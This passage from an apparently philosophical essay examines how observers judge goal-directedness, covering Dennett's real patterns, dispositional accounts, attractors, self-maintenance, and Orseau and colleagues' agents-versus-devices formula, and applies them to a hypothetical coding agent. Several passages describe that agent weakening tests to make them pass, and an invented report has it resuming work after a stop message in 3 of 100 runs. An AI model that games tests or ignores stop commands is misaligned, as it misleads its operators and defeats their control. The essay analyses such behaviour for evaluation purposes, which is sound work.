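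The experimenters then compared the agent's moves with the map they had decoded. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. This suggests that many mistakes came from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some of the agreement may be chance, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good on an open grid.

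It is less clear that the model uses the information the probe found. When the experimenters altered the activations as if the agent or the goal had moved, the model's choices changed only if every layer was altered at once. A probe for the goal square also can't show that the agent aims to reach it, because an agent trained to avoid the square would need to represent its position too. In this experiment, the experimenters knew the goal because they had written it in the prompt.

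### Dennett's real patterns

Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, people use its physical state and the laws of physics. From the design stance, they rely on what it was built to do, as when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. From the intentional stance, they treat it as having beliefs and desires and ask what would be sensible for it to do. Most people would predict a chess program's next move this way.

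Rajcic and Søgaard argue that accepting this account means giving up on objective measurement, because several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. But the interpreter doesn't decide whether an interpretation predicts well.

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett defends a mild form of realism about beliefs and desires by discussing centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is only an abstract point, but engineers can use it to predict when a bus will tip over. Dennett contrasts it with an equally well-defined but useless point, "Dennett's lost sock center", which is the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost.

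According to the philosopher of science McAllister, Dennett proposed two criteria for telling real patterns from spurious ones: whether the pattern carries over to new cases, and whether it allows a shorter description. The second can be checked by calculation. For example, the mouse in the corridor goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Recording 1,000 of its moves as "left" or "right" takes 1,000 bits, at one bit per move. If the reader knows where the cheese was each time, recording only whether the mouse went towards it takes about 722 bits with an ideal code, plus a few to explain the rule.

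The saving is 0.278 bits per move, which is the mouse's MEG score of 0.19 converted from natural logarithms to base 2. For a mouse that wanders at random, no code saves anything on average, whatever the observer hopes to find. Another observer might look for a different pattern and find a different saving, but both savings would be facts about the mouse's moves.

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised an objection about an alien who could predict everything from physics. *Dennett y el realismo fisicista* reports Dennett's reply that the alien would miss something real even if it could compute all the local physical causes. It could calculate every step the coding agent takes after someone restores an old file, renames a file or removes a package. Its three long calculations would each happen to end with 200 passing tests, and it would have no reason to expect the same result after a fourth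 perturbation.

In *Le patternalisme de Dennett*, Engel (1995) objects that the notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate for Dennett's purposes. The metal bar supports this objection. "The temperature evens out" describes what happens in the bar very briefly, and it holds for new bars too. A pattern can therefore meet Dennett's criteria for being real without being a goal.

### Goal-directedness as a power

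A stricter realist would say that goal-directedness belongs to the system whether or not it helps anyone predict anything. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) explores this view through systems that fail to reach their goals. If a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and no mouse comes out, its crouching fits the goal of catching a mouse, but it would also fit the goal of catching a bird.

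Asking what the cat would do if a mouse appeared doesn't always reveal whether it is waiting for one. Its owner might offer it salmon at that very moment, and it would forget the mouse, even though it had been waiting for one. An observer who goes only by results can also attribute a goal that an animal doesn't have. If a bird of prey always misjudged its attack and wounded its prey in every trial, the observer would conclude that it was trying to wound, when it was trying to kill.

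Interference is hard to rule out because nobody can list everything that might interfere. A general exception doesn't help, since "the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it" is true of any cat, whatever it is waiting for. Philosophers had the same problem defining dispositions, such as fragility, by what would happen in various conditions. Many concluded that a disposition is a real power, and that facts about what would happen depend on that power. Tugby suggests treating goal-directedness the same way, but does not claim to have ruled out the alternatives.

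If this is right, a recovery rate is evidence of goal-directedness, not goal-directedness itself, so a perturbation test can give the wrong result even if nobody miscounts the recoveries. This fits what most people would say about the cat and the salmon. But it doesn't make the observer's task easier, because somebody still has to choose the trials that provide evidence about which power the cat has.

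Tugby also mentions a proposal by the philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman very close to the recovery rate. They suggest that something has a disposition if it would behave in the relevant way in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. The "suitable proportion" corresponds to the threshold, and the "relevant cases" correspond to the perturbation distribution. A museum and a removal company might agree on how hard a knock would break a vase but disagree about whether it is fragile, because they have different thresholds.

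### Attractors and fields

Another approach is to take the target from the system's own dynamics. An attractor is a state, or set of states, that a system moves towards and returns to after a small disturbance. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson cite a 2023 account by the systems theorist Francis Heylighen that explains goal-directedness in terms of attractors and how systems compensate for disturbances. The square-root program has attractors at 1.41421 and −1.41421, so an observer who says it is heading for 5 is wrong.

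On this account, too many states count as targets. Death and crashing are attractors too, since a dead mouse stays dead and a crashed program stays crashed. One repair is to count only states that a system maintains by using energy. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) similarly describes agents as far from equilibrium, with goals in place of equilibria. This excludes both death and the metal bar, whose even temperature is an equilibrium.

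But flames and hurricanes also keep going by using energy. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) object in *A Matter of Time* that returning to a stable state is too permissive a test, since flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells can all do it. They argue that if any state an observer can pick out counts as a goal, we can no longer tell a norm the system produces from a function someone else gives it.

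Testing for an attractor also requires choices. Cool and colleagues treated the moving patterns in Lenia as attractors, and had to decide when a damaged pattern had recovered. They took 5,400 snapshots of each undisturbed pattern, worked out its typical form, and used the largest deviation from that form as the limit. They counted a pattern as recovered if its average deviation over five frames stayed below the limit. Although they chose this method, the pattern's natural variation determined the value of the limit.

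In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea look for the source of direction in a larger physical structure, which they call a field. A dung beetle leaves a dung pile in a straight line, even over stones and through grass, because the polarized light in the sky guides it. When experimenters blocked the beetles' view of the sky with small shields, the beetles couldn't find their way. An experimenter can therefore test the account by blocking a supposed field and seeing whether the behaviour loses its direction.

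By this account, even a rock falling down a well is goal-directed, though only minimally, because gravity directs it. Babcock and McShea reserve agency for systems that direct themselves through internal fields. A swimmer caught in a rip current and one escaping noisy children may both move away from the shore, but only the second does so as an agent. A hurricane has some agency too, because its large rotating mass directs the eye within it.

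Babcock and McShea accept that their definition makes a hurricane agentic, since they think agency comes in degrees, though many people would take this as a sign that the definition is wrong. A bigger problem for finding targets is that a field gives a direction but no stopping point. A rock falling down a well would fall further if somebody dug the well deeper, so the observer made "the bottom of the well" its target. The degree of agency also depends on what is inside the system, which Babcock and McShea admit can be unclear. For many behaviours, the agent may be an ant colony and not a single ant.

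### Systems that maintain themselves

Abel and colleagues took most of their definition of agency from *Defining Agency* (2009), in which Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde reach a very different conclusion about boundaries. The three agree that observers often draw boundaries for convenience. A table, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. But they think a genuine agent distinguishes itself from its surroundings. A living cell, for instance, makes its own membrane, and the membrane holds in the chemicals that produce it.

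A cell also seems to have a target of its own, because some of the things it does keep it alive and others don't, whatever an observer thinks. Barandiaran and colleagues define agency as an autonomous organization that adaptively regulates its exchanges with its environment and so helps to sustain itself. They don't restrict the definition to living things.

They also argue that boundaries can't all come from observers. If an agent needed an observer to separate it from its environment, that observer would be an agent too and would need another observer, and so on without end. This is a good argument against the idea that agents exist only because somebody draws a boundary around them. It doesn't refute the more modest idea that a verdict is relative to a boundary, because an observer can choose a boundary without needing a second observer to define the first.

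López-Díaz and Gershenson set a stricter standard, requiring a system to keep rebuilding the structures that make its own processes possible. When an enzyme in a cell breaks down, the cell makes another, but a thermostat doesn't make new thermostats. They count a system as goal-directed if its activity tends to maintain the conditions it needs to survive, and as an agent only if it also adjusts to its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen.

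This leaves the observer less to choose, but they still have to pick a timescale, because the parts of a cell wear out and get replaced at different speeds. A structure that looks permanent over a second may be temporary over a day. Measurements of how fast each part decays can guide the choice.

Another difficulty is that people pursue goals that don't help them survive, as hunger strikers do. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, describe goals as temporary attractors linked to maintaining a whole organization of perceiving and acting. This might cover the hunger striker, who maintains a way of life by starving the body. But the more an observer includes in the "self", the easier it is to connect any goal to self-maintenance.

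### Goals that someone else assigns

The self-maintenance view implies that most artefacts have no goals of their own. Barandiaran and colleagues say people usually call a robot an agent only because its parts move as a unit and it does something that its designer or an observer finds useful. López-Díaz and Gershenson likewise treat the purpose of a hammer or thermostat as external. The coding agent would belong in the same category, because its operator gives it the job, a company pays for the electricity, and engineers replace the servers when they fail.

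This distinction matters if we ask whether anything is good or bad for the system itself. Running out of food harms the cell itself, whereas a failed test suite is a problem for the operator.

The purpose someone assigns to a system matters much less for predicting what the system will do, and even knowing what its designers wanted isn't enough. Tugby recalls Rosenblueth and Wiener's 1950 point that a weapon might in fact be organised to kill innocent people, contrary to its designer's intentions. Similarly, the coding agent got tests to pass more often than it produced working software. Its recovery rates are a better guide to what it will do than the purpose its operator assigned, because they are facts about the agent rather than the operator.

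The difference between organisms and machines may not be permanent. López-Díaz and Gershenson don't think having an internal purpose is enough to separate every organism from every possible machine. A program that earned money, rented its own servers and replaced its failed copies would do some of what a cell does, though it would still depend on people to make the chips.

### Is goal-directedness like velocity?

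A passenger walking forward at 1 metre per second on a train moving at 30 metres per second is moving at 31 metres per second relative to the ground. Velocity depends on the frame of reference, but that does not make it subjective. At everyday speeds, the rule for converting between frames is *v*′ = *v* − *u*, where *v* is the velocity in the old frame, *v*′ the velocity in the new one, and *u* the velocity of the new frame relative to the old one. Someone on the train who knows *v* and *u* can calculate what someone on the platform will measure.

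Goal-directedness is like velocity in that two observers who use the same frame should get the same result, here a recovery rate, apart from sampling error. Unlike with velocity, no rule converts a recovery rate from one frame to another. Suppose a second coding agent also recovers from 90% of perturbations when the three kinds get equal weight. If another observer gives missing packages 80% of the weight, they can't calculate the new rate from the 90% figure alone.

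| | Original agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Old file | 95% | 100% |
| Renamed file | 90% | 100% |
| Missing package | 85% | 70% |
| Recovery rate with equal weights | 90% | 90% |
| Recovery rate with weights 10/10/80 | 86.5% | 76% |

Both agents have an overall rate of 90% in one frame, but their rates in the other are 86.5% and 76%. An observer who knows only an agent's overall rate in the first frame therefore can't calculate its rate in the second.

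An observer who has kept the separate rates can calculate the result for any weights. Records of when each run finished also let the observer recalculate it for any shorter time limit, and records of the final files do the same for many other targets. A log of each attempt can show how the model did with and without its harness. Translating a verdict from one set of choices to another requires these detailed records, whereas translating a velocity between frames in physics requires only that velocity and the relative motion of the frames.

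Some verdicts also hold across many frames. A weighted average can't be lower than the lowest rate in it, so the original agent scores at least 85%, and passes an 80% threshold, however an observer weights these three perturbations. Similarly, observers on the train and on the platform disagree about how fast two passengers are moving, but at everyday speeds they agree on how fast one is moving relative to the other.

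*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) takes a similar approach. It defines agents relative to stated time horizons and "lenses", which determine what an observer distinguishes, and compares systems only when these choices match. This makes the comparison fair, but doesn't show how either system would be judged under different choices.

The analogy also fails because some of the observer's frames for goal-directedness are better than others. Nobody has a reason to adopt a frame in which a rock is trying to prove that it is a rock, for example. In physics, no frame that moves at a constant velocity is more correct than another, because the laws of physics are the same in all of them.

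Translation is impossible if the new frame includes something nobody has tested or recorded. For example, the rates for old files, renamed files and missing packages are almost no help in predicting what the agent will do when its operator types "Please stop".

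## How can observers reach the same verdict?

If observers disagree about whether the coding agent will stop when told to, they can tell it to stop and record what happens. Other disagreements persist even when everyone has the same complete records. For example, one observer may think the agent is trying to get the tests to pass, while another thinks it is a program that reacts to error messages. To narrow such disagreements, observers could state their prior beliefs, prefer the simplest explanation, agree on the test conditions in advance, or look for verdicts that hold under many different conditions.

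### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) calculates the probability that a system is an agent by comparing two kinds of description. A device description gives a rule for what the system does in each situation. An agent description gives a goal and assumes that the system usually does whatever best serves that goal.

The device description is better for a falling stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "switch on the heating when the room is cold" is about as short as "keep the room near the set temperature". The network that suggested moves for the Go program AlphaGo can play well without looking ahead. Its device description is an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

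This comparison may also deal with the metal bar, which can get a perfect score on maximum entropy goal-directedness. The short device description "heat flows to the colder half" predicts the bar's behavior as well as any goal does.

An observer doesn't know in advance which rule or goal is the right one, so Orseau and colleagues average over all of them. If *x* is the record of what the system observed and *y* the record of what it did, the two mixtures are

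*M*_d = Σ *w*_d × *d*(*y* | *x*) and *M*_g = Σ *w*_u × π_u(*y* | *x*).

In the device mixture *M*_d, *d* is one possible rule and *w*_d is the weight the observer gave it beforehand. In the agent mixture *M*_g, *u* is one possible goal, *w*_u is its weight, and π_u is the policy of an agent that pursues it. Each mixture is the probability that the observer would have given to this behaviour in advance, knowing only that the system was a device or only that it was an agent. If both were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

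P(agent | *x*, *y*) = *M*_g / (*M*_g + *M*_d).

Orseau and colleagues call this probability subjective because it depends on the observer's priors. But the priors are now written down, so someone who disagrees with them can substitute others and recalculate.

### Four balloons and 280 trillion devices

The formula was tried in a simulated grid with walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. A triangle moves up, down, left or right. The balloons are the possible goals, and an agent takes one of the best moves towards its balloon except for occasional random slips.

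A device reacts only to the square in front of it and to its own last move. The square can contain a wall, one of the four balloons or nothing, and the last move can be any of four, which makes 6 × 4 = 24 situations. A deterministic device always makes the same one of four moves in a given situation, so there are 4²⁴ such devices, or about 280 trillion. The mixture also includes devices that deviate from their rules at random.

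The experimenters moved the triangle along various paths and computed how well each mixture predicted them. The table lists −log *M*_d and −log *M*_g, using natural logarithms, so a lower number means a better prediction.

| Path | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Along the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
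| To the blue balloon in 66 steps (the shortest way takes 36) | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |

On the straight path, the log-odds favour the agent mixture by 6.85, so the odds of an agent are e^6.85, or about 940 to 1. On the inefficient path to the blue balloon, the odds are about 98,000 to 1. Orseau and colleagues explain that this balloon is so hard to reach that reaching it at all is stronger evidence for an agent than the detours are against one.

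The 92% for random moves means much less than it seems to, because the formula divides all the probability between agents and devices and so gives a verdict even if neither description fits. If an observer instead gives every move a probability of ¼, the corresponding number is 100 × log 4 = 138.6, which is better than either mixture. An observer should therefore report both the odds and how well the better mixture fits.

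These verdicts assume that the observer started with even odds that the triangle was an agent. An observer who started at 1% would reach about 90% after the straight path, and 99.9% after the path to the blue balloon. An observer who started at one in a million would reach only about 9% after the path to the blue balloon.

### Which priors wash out

In the general version of the method, the device mixture includes every rule that a computer can carry out. A rule whose program is ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, as environments do in Legg and Hutter's formula. The weights again depend on the programming language, so two observers using different languages may give the same rule weights of 2^−20 and 2^−60.

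This disagreement soon stops mattering for prediction. The correct rule is one term in the sum, so *M*_d is at least the weight of that rule times the probability it gives to the record. The first observer's predictions therefore lose at most 20 bits compared with those of someone who knew the rule from the start, and the second observer's lose at most 60 bits. These limits apply to the whole record, however long it is, so over 10,000 steps the second observer loses at most 0.006 bits per step on average.

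But the two observers may still disagree about whether the system is an agent. A general programming language can also express a program that takes a goal, works out the best action and carries it out. With such an interpreter, every agent also appears in the list of devices. If the interpreter takes *c* bits, *M*_d is never less than 2^−*c* times *M*_g, so with even prior odds the probability of an agent can never exceed

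2^*c* / (2^*c* + 1).

For *c* = 10 this ceiling is 99.9%, and for *c* = 3 it is 89%. More evidence can't raise it, and *c* depends on the programming language. This limit is a special case of the invariance theorem, which says that switching languages changes the length of any description by at most a fixed amount. If an observer starts with odds of a million to one against an agent and uses a language with *c* = 10, evidence can never bring those odds below about a thousand to one against.

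The grid avoids this ceiling because its devices look only one square ahead and can't plan a route. If the triangle keeps making efficient trips to the same balloon from new starting points, the evidence for an agent can keep growing.

For the general case, Orseau and colleagues consider a prior that also penalizes programs for running longer. This prior penalizes the interpreter, because planning takes time. But the agent mixture isn't penalized for its planning time, so almost everything might then look like an agent. They suggest compensating by giving goals lower weights, for instance 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^−ℓ, but the observer has to decide how much to lower them.

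### Behaviour that the lists leave out

The set of goals an observer considers can matter even more than the weights on those goals. On another path, the triangle seemed to head for the magenta balloon and then changed course for the green one. The device mixture scored 64.5 and an agent mixture with fixed goals scored 92.1, where lower is better, so the verdict was that the triangle was a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent mixture's score improved to 30.3, and the verdict changed to an agent with near certainty.

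Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to the method. If a system makes only one choice between two options, "go left" is already about as short as a description can be, so a description of the system's goal can't be shorter. The method is also based only on what a system actually does, so it may classify a rock that happens to block a pipe as an agent that wants to reduce the flow.

The formula works on any record, though, including one from runs in which somebody widened the pipe or moved the balloon. Using such records would largely resolve the objection about the rock, but the observers would then have to agree on which perturbations to include.

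### Why simplicity isn't enough

Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent's mistakes are random. People and AI systems also make systematic mistakes, so an observer usually has to infer both what a system wants and what mistakes it makes in pursuing it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that an observer can't separate the two from behaviour alone, even by preferring simple explanations.

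An observer can describe a system by a reward function *R*, which represents what the system wants, and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into a policy π. The planner contains all of the system's skill, carelessness and bias. The pair fits the system's behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π. For any policy and any reward function, some planner satisfies this equation, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce that policy regardless.

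If the coding agent repairs the program when a bug is easy to fix and weakens the test when a bug is hard to fix, all of these explanations fit its behavior.

| What the agent wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Working software | Well for easy bugs, carelessly for difficult ones |
| To act exactly as it does | Perfectly |
| To avoid acting exactly as it does | As badly as possible |
| Nothing | By a fixed rule that ignores what it wants |
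| Broken software | By the method in the first row, with the goal reversed |

Further perturbations can't help, because all five explanations give the same policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the system would do in every situation.

Choosing the explanation with the shortest program does not help either. A full explanation is enough to work out the policy, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The explanations in the second, third and fourth rows add only a few instructions to that description, so they are about as short as possible. The explanation in the last row is almost the same length as the one in the first, since it differs only in reversing the goal and then reversing it back.

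The explanation that most people would give is probably longer, because it has to specify when and how the agent is careless. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without a formal proof. One of their examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, affects how much that person will pay for something. An explanation that includes anchoring also has to give the strength of the effect and account for why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

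The argument applies to any reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character, but they would need to know which explanation is sensible before designing it.

This result matters less for the perturbation test than for claims about preferences. The recovery rate depends only on the policy, so observers who accept different rows of the table can still agree that the agent gets the tests to pass in 90% of runs. But they will disagree about what a more capable version would do. An observer who thinks the agent wants working software should expect that version to repair the difficult bugs too, while one who thinks it wants to act as it does now should expect it to keep weakening the tests.

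People still often agree about what others want. If a chess player leaves a queen where the opponent can capture it without losing a piece, most onlookers call it a blunder and don't conclude that the player wanted to lose it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. These assumptions aren't universal. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently.

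Observers of an AI system can write down such assumptions as part of their frame. Orseau and colleagues assumed four goals and random slips. Everitt and colleagues compared models' results with their abilities and assumed that a model tries hard on small tasks. Other observers may reject these assumptions, but they will know what they disagree about.

### Fixing the conditions in advance

*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil, 2026) treats the boundary, the scale of observation and the time horizon as parts of an experiment's specification. It studies rings of 210 cells, each with a value of 0 or 1. A fixed rule updates each cell based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Ten consecutive cells are the candidate agent and follow one rule, while the other 200 are the environment and follow another.

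The experimenters flip one cell and compare the next 32 steps with what would have happened without the flip. Let *X* be the average effect on the environment of flips inside the candidate agent, and *Y* the average effect on the candidate agent of flips in the environment. The direction of influence is then

α = (*X* − *Y*) / (*X* + *Y*),

which runs from −1, if all influence goes inwards, to 1, if it all goes outwards. For one pair of rules, α was −0.44 when the candidate agent was 6 cells wide and +0.12 when it was 20 cells wide.

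Moving the boundary may not be what reversed the verdict, because the extra 14 cells also switched to the candidate agent's rule. LuValle and colleagues themselves point out that the experiment therefore compared two different systems. To test the effect of the boundary alone, an observer has to leave the system unchanged and only redraw the boundary, as with the two ways of counting the harness's later attempts in the same log.

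*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* compares systems only under matched choices, but some of its examples show that such choices can still mislead. In one, a timer determines what happens next and the agent's actions have no effect. An observer who mistakes the timer's signal for an action finds that the agent has 1 bit of control, enough to choose between two outcomes, when the correct figure is 0. Similarly, if a scheduled job restores the coding agent's database every night, two observers might both credit the agent with the repair and agree on a recovery rate that is too high.

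In another example, a simulated agent moves left or right around a ring. In one version of the ring, the effect of a move depends on when the agent makes it, and in the other it doesn't. Over one step, the agent has 1.05 bits of control over its position in both versions. Over two steps, it has 1.66 bits in one and 1.12 in the other. Observers who had agreed to look one step ahead would find no difference between the two versions.

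Observers also have to agree on a measure that includes the target. LuValle and colleagues describe a controller that receives a random 0 or 1 and has to produce the same number. Its sensor gets the number wrong 10% of the time, its memory 5% and its output 10%, so it succeeds with probability

(1 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8) / 2 = 0.788.

A second controller is identical except that it reverses its action, so it succeeds only 21.2% of the time. At each stage, exactly the same amount of information passes through both controllers. Observers who measured only information flow would agree that the two are equal, although only the first usually does the task.

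### Predictions before perturbations

Observers can also write down their predictions before they perturb the system. In *Agency at the Interface*, Horibe and Suzuki (2025) distinguish a system's own dynamics from an observer's "as-if" model of it, and argue that a good match between the two in unchanging conditions proves little.

One example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which turns down its genes for using oxygen when its surroundings get warmer, because in its usual habitat warmth comes before a loss of oxygen. "It reacts to heat" and "it prepares for a lack of oxygen" both fit this behaviour. When experimenters reversed the usual relation between warmth and oxygen, the bacteria evolved a weaker response, which a fixed rule about heat would not have predicted.

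Horibe and Suzuki classify a bacterium as a minimal agent but a language model as not an agent, because people designed the language model's training to meet an external objective. Two observers could agree on every prediction about the coding agent and still disagree about whether it is an agent in this sense, since that depends on where its organization came from. Horibe and Suzuki also acknowledge that the measures they discuss are still external evaluations of a system.

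Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, revisit an old claim that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it. In their version, the observer imposes the model from outside, and the model may be trivial. So even if observers agreed that a thermostat "has a model" of the room, they would learn little from that about what is inside the thermostat.

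### What makes a frame reasonable?

Observers don't have to agree on a single frame if all the frames they consider reasonable give the same verdict. LuValle and colleagues propose a score for this kind of agreement, though they haven't measured it on any system. An observer takes a set of justified boundaries for the same system, measures its behaviour under each one, and calculates

robustness = 1 − the average distance of these results from a reference result,

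with every distance between 0 and 1. They warn that a system which does nothing would get a perfect score, because it does nothing under every boundary. If observers used the data to choose the boundaries, they should also check the result on new data.

Any such average depends on which frames the observer includes. If the coding agent passes in 7 of 8 frames, its share is 88%. If the observer adds ten slight variations of the frame in which it fails, the share drops to 7 of 18, or 39%. Naming the choice that changes the verdict is more informative.

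Most of the advice Kenton and colleagues give on choosing variables for a causal model also applies to frames. It should be clear how to measure each variable and intervene on it. The possible values of a variable should cover every case without overlapping. No value of one variable should rule out a value of another, so a model of the coding agent shouldn't treat "number of tests that pass" and "whether all tests pass" as separate variables.

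A frame should also make it possible to fail, and observers should settle on it before they see the results.

These requirements still allow many frames. Kenton and colleagues also recommend variables for the aspects of the environment that people care about, which depend on the purpose of the test. The next table compares two purposes.

| | Reliability | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Will the agent finish the job if nobody is watching? | Can people still stop or redirect the agent? |
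| Perturbations | Missing packages, old files, crashed databases | Messages to stop, new instructions, withdrawn permissions |
| Weights | How often each perturbation occurs in practice | None, with a separate result for each perturbation |
| Boundary | The model and harness that the customer will use | The same, plus anything the agent has started |
| A worrying result | The agent gives up | The agent carries on |

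An assessor of loss of control has to include the operator's interventions to answer the question, and no amount of evidence about missing packages can make up for leaving them out. An assessor of reliability may leave them out if the customer only wants to know what happens when nobody intervenes. But if the operator often changes the job halfway through, the reliability assessor needs to include new instructions too.

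The purpose also affects the threshold. A company might be happy with an agent that finishes 80% of its jobs overnight, but few people would accept a stop command that works 80% of the time. Averages are less useful for assessing loss of control, because they can hide the fact that an agent ignores rare messages to stop.

The reliability assessor may report that the agent is very persistent, while the other assessor reports that it gives up as soon as anyone asks it to, and both can be right.

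### A completed report on the coding agent

Here is a report on the coding agent for a team that wants to leave it running overnight. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To decide whether the agent can repair tests overnight without supervision |
| Boundary | The model, the harness and the agent's file of notes are the system; the code base, the servers and the operator are outside it |
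| Description of states | The text of every file and the result of every test |
| Target | All 200 tests pass |
| Perturbations and weights | Old file restored, file renamed, package uninstalled; one third each, with one perturbation per run and 100 runs of each kind |
| Time | Two hours |
| Threshold | 80%, chosen before the runs |
| Baseline | The suite passes in 5 of 100 runs without the agent |
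| Operator's place | Outside the system; sets the target at the start and sends nothing during these runs |
| Result | Recovery in 95, 90 and 85 runs out of 100, or 90% overall, with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points |
| Verdict | Goal-directed with respect to passing the tests |
| Separate runs with a message to stop | The agent stopped and stayed idle in 97 of 100 runs; in the other 3 it resumed work after a routine reminder from the harness |

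As before, no change in the weights of these three perturbations could reverse the verdict. Each of the following changes would.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| The target also requires that nobody has weakened a test | The recovery rate falls to 72% |
| The time limit is less than 75 minutes | Fewer than 240 of the 300 runs recover in time |
| The threshold is above 90% | The same 90% is no longer enough |
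| The notes are part of the environment, and deleting them gets more than 14% of the weight | The rate falls below 80%, because the agent recovers from this only 20% of the time |
| Messages to stop count as perturbations and get more than 12% of the weight | The rate falls below 80%, because the suite passes in only 8 of those 100 runs |

If deleting the notes gets weight *w* and the original perturbations share the rest, the recovery rate is 0.90(1 − *w*) + 0.20*w*. This falls below 0.80 when *w* is more than 1/7, so the limit on the weight is about 14%. If a message to stop gets weight *w* instead, 0.08 replaces 0.20 and the limit is about 12%.

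The report supports leaving the agent to work overnight if the team only needs a passing test suite by morning, but not if the tests must also remain as strict as before.

Someone assessing loss of control would be more interested in the 3 runs in which the agent resumed work. With only 100 runs, the true rate of resuming could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 8%. This assessor would want many more runs in which the operator tells the agent to stop, and would probably ask the team to switch off the harness's reminders after that message.
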